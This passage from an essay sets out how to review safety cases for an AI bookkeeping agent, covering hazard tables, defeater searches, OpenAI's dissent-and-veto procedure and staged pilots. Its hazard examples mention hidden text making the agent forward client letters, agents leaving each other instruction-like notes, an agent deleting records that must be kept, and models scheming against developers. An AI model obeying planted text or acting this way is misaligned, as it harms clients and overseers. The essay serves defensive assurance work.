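| The agent accepts a forged invoice | A "supplier" whose email account has been hacked changes banks | Counts a match, and checks that the tests include mail from a supplier's real address |
| The agent prepares a payment for the same invoice twice | The firm pays a bill twice | Counts a match |
| The agent reminds a customer who has already paid (set aside) | The same | Counts a match, and reads the reason |
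| The agent charges the wrong rate of sales tax (set aside because an accountant checks the tax return) | The same | Counts a match, and asks how many customers have an accountant |
| Hidden text makes the agent forward client letters | – | Nothing further |
| A payment changes after approval | – | Nothing further |
| Criminals take over the update server | – | Nothing further |
| – | The firm's own invoices go out with the wrong bank details | Asks for a new claim and tests |
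| – | The agent tidies a folder and deletes records that the firm must keep for the tax office | Checks whether the agent can delete files |
| – | An employee leaves, and the agent keeps following that employee's standing instructions | Asks who can see and cancel them |

As expected, the bookkeeper missed three technical hazards, but she or he also found three that the engineers had missed. The tax error, which both groups identified, is also useful. The developer set it aside because an accountant would catch it, but a bookkeeper is likely to know that many small firms file their own returns.

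The two-team formula gives a total of about 12 hazards (7 × 7 ÷ 4), two more than the ten in the table, but with one fewer match it would give about 16. With lists this short, the individual entries are more useful than the estimate.

An easier way to find omissions is to compare a company's list of risks with its competitors' lists. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that some risks are conspicuously missing from Anthropic's 104-page first risk report. It proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, where Anthropic would explain any omission of a risk that appears in another major lab's safety plan. This would catch a risk that one company had overlooked, but not one that the whole industry had missed.

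No published trial seems to have compared reviewers who write their own lists first with reviewers who don't, so the support for this practice is indirect. The fault tree experiment suggests that people who see a list first are more likely to miss what it leaves out, and separate teams of analysts have often produced noticeably different lists for the same system.

### A table with empty cells

The reviewer can also build a table with a row for every loss, every hazard and every permission the agent has. The other columns give the claim that deals with it, the evidence for the claim, and the reason why the evidence supports the claim. Part of the table for the office agent might look like this:

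| Starting point | Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: the firm's money goes to the wrong party | No more than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong party | Invoice tests and the approval trial | The two error rates multiply to one in 20,000 |
| Hazard: the bank has an instruction to pay the wrong account | No payment changes after approval | 48 tests of altered payments | They cover four details, three moments and all four tools |
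| Permission: read client letters | The agent never sends them outside the firm | | |
| Permission: browse the web | | | |
| Permission: send email | | Complaints during the pilot | |

The developer has made a claim about client letters but has not tested it. It has made no claim about browsing, so nobody has decided what the agent must not do on the web. For email, the developer counted complaints without first saying how many would be too many.

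The last column is included because evidence can be listed beside a claim without supporting it. Feakins and colleagues object that the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues links one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, directly to evidence with no argument in between.

The reviewer should take the permissions from a working installation, as when checking an STPA diagram. Software can list every permission an agent has, so this part of the table can be complete, unlike a list of losses. Some failures require two tools, so the table should also include pairs of tools. Four tools make only six pairs, but ten make 45, and the reviewer might then cover only the pairs in which one tool can read private data and the other can send it out.

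Engineers have long kept a similar record, the hazard log, which lists hazards that still need to be dealt with and may be linked to a system that assigns the work. But a hazard log starts from hazards people have already found, whereas a row for each permission could plausibly prompt them to find new ones, though this is untested. A full cell can also mislead, as the "tolerable" rating for the Nimrod's fire hazard did, so the reviewer still has to read what is in the cells.

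### Searching for defeaters

To look for defeaters, the reviewer takes each claim in turn and writes down specific reasons why it might be false or its evidence too weak. The developer answers each one with evidence or leaves it open, and the record goes to whoever decides on the release. For the claim that staff miss no more than one wrong payment in 20, the record might contain:

- The planted typing errors were easier to spot than forgeries. *Open: the trial contained no forgeries.*
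- Staff knew that the company was watching. *Open.*
- A manager on holiday might lend a colleague the login. *Answered: the payment software asks for a fingerprint.*
- Staff may become careless after months without an error. *Open: the trial lasted two days.*

With three of the four still open, the decision-maker can see that the figure of one in 20 is little more than a guess.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) made this search central to its method. It reports that safety cases had worked well for conventional systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply the method to frontier AI and supply a checklist of defeaters for the argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They want "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company to take part, because a developer's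 own search may not be thorough or credible. They also try to assign probabilities to the defeaters but concede that credible numbers are very hard to get.

Many practitioners already work this way. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews in which all 19 participants relied on review and 12 had used defeaters. Many also used checklists, which are good for catching known mistakes but not unfamiliar ones. Published examples are scarcer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that often turned up partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters. The final set was six safety arguments from ten papers, including some by the same researchers, and the paper sorts the defeaters into seven broad categories.

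*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the trial on a frontier safety case, in which an outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. The reviewers first checked the argument's structure. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, unresolved defeaters, and missing explanations of why the lower claims were enough to support the higher ones. Two reviewers then took a branch each, examined the logic of every step, and criticised each other's work. They recorded the results as defeaters, attached to the parts of the argument they affected.

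The trial showed that an outside team can find serious gaps in a frontier safety case by looking for defeaters to each claim. No second team reviewed the same case by another method, so we don't know whether this finds more than careful reading would. The search also starts from the developer's own claims. It is most likely to uncover a missing scenario where the developer hasn't explained why a set of lower claims is enough to support the claim above them, because the reviewer can then ask what else belongs in the set.

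Someone can go further and write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested reviewing a similar "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections are a reason to try the idea on a small scale first, but they do not rule out a short countercase on a few important claims.

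### Replaying past incidents

A reviewer can take a failure that happened elsewhere and check whether the safety case covers a similar one. Reports of such failures have become easier to find. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months.

The reviewer describes the incident in general terms and works out the equivalent for the product under review. The reviewer then looks for the claim that this equivalent incident would contradict, and the test that would have given warning. If there is no such claim, the safety case has a gap.

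Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another in a shared internal service. The reviewer of the office agent could ask whether agents at different firms share any storage, such as a library of email templates, where one agent could leave text that another would read as an instruction. In the GPT-4o case, users liked a flattering model. Customers might likewise give high ratings to an agent that never bothers them about doubtful invoices, so the reviewer could also check that the safety case doesn't use those ratings as evidence that the agent handles invoices well.

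Hindsight makes it easy to be generous when judging whether a safety case covers a past incident, so the reviewer should accept only a claim that was already in the document and a test that the developer had already run. Even with this rule, checking against past incidents will not reveal a new kind of failure. No one appears to have published a trial of this procedure on an AI safety case.

### OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes

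OpenAI has proposed building some of this opposition into its own decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) recommends structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

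Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review steps in OpenAI's guidelines. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

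The guidelines also provide for internal oversight bodies to see the safety case and for auditors to have enough access to check it. The company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. According to Ifeng's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. Without this tracing, a fault found in one model could survive in its successors.

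Requiring the training team to respond to the dissenter's criticism is better than inviting comments, since the team can't ignore it. But the dissenter reads the safety case before criticising it, and so may overlook the same things as the people who wrote it. The procedure would be better if the dissenter listed hazards before reading the case.

The vetoes have a similar limitation. All three leaders read the same safety case and the same dissenting report, so they could easily miss a scenario that neither document mentions. If each leader had a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw and they judged independently, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), but relying on the same documents could make the actual chance lower.

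Little is known about how the guidelines work in practice. OpenAI says it is implementing them internally and expects to revise them. On the same day, it announced a pause in training its latest models, but attributed it to agents' unexpected behaviour rather than a veto. No dissenting report or use of the veto by a leader has become public.

Dissent also depends on whether people feel safe disagreeing. At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. According to news reports, the reason was alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are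 right about their former colleagues' fear, employees will be reluctant to write a frank dissenting report, regardless of the guidelines.

### Small-scale release and reopening the case

The last check is to release the product to a few customers and watch what happens. This can reveal scenarios that no reviewer imagined, and it avoids the problem of models detecting that they are being tested, because the customers are real.

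A larger pilot is more likely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a failure affects one firm in 1,000 each month. A three-month pilot with 20 firms has about a 6% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). With 500 firms, the chance is about 78%. If the maker went straight from 20 firms to 50,000, it would probably discover the failure when about 50 firms were affected in the first month. Expanding in steps gives the maker a much better chance of finding the failure while few firms are exposed, provided that somebody would notice it.

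Developers already introduce new models in stages inside their own companies. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Amodei acknowledges that this is short but argues that it gives researchers more time to study the model first.

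Monitoring is useful for a safety case only if the results can reopen it. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers maintain a safety case until they retire the system, and one critic in their field coined the term "shelf-ware" for safety cases that nobody looks at again. The maker of the office agent could agree in advance on triggers such as these, with invented limits:

| Change | How the maker finds out | What happens |
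|---|---|---|
| New tool | The product reports every new connection | The agent can't use the tool until someone has filled in its row in the linking table |
| New model | The maker schedules the update | The maker repeats the tests and rereads every open defeater |
| New use | More than 2% of a week's jobs fit no listed scenario | Someone reads a sample of them and adds the missing scenarios |
| Failure or near miss | A customer reports it, or the bank recalls a payment | The maker suspends the permission involved until it has reviewed the claim |

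New uses are the hardest to catch because customers rarely report them. A firm that starts running its payroll through the agent may see this as routine spreadsheet work. The maker has to look for such changes in the records, so customers must agree to give it access.

Some triggers can stop an AI system automatically. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that halts an internal process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The office agent can email a client's confidential letter in about a second, much less than either of these response times.

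David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, made a broader version of this point after resigning. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that learning by trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Such failures are acceptable when someone can repair them. But trial and error is a bad way to find out that the agent leaks clients' letters, and those clients never agreed to take part in the pilot.

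The maker has to address harm that nobody can undo before the first customer starts. It can remove the permission that allows the harm, or it can make the harm reversible, for instance by holding every email with an attachment for an hour so that an employee can cancel it. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue. A pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone does, as long as the emails in that part of the pilot contain nothing confidential.
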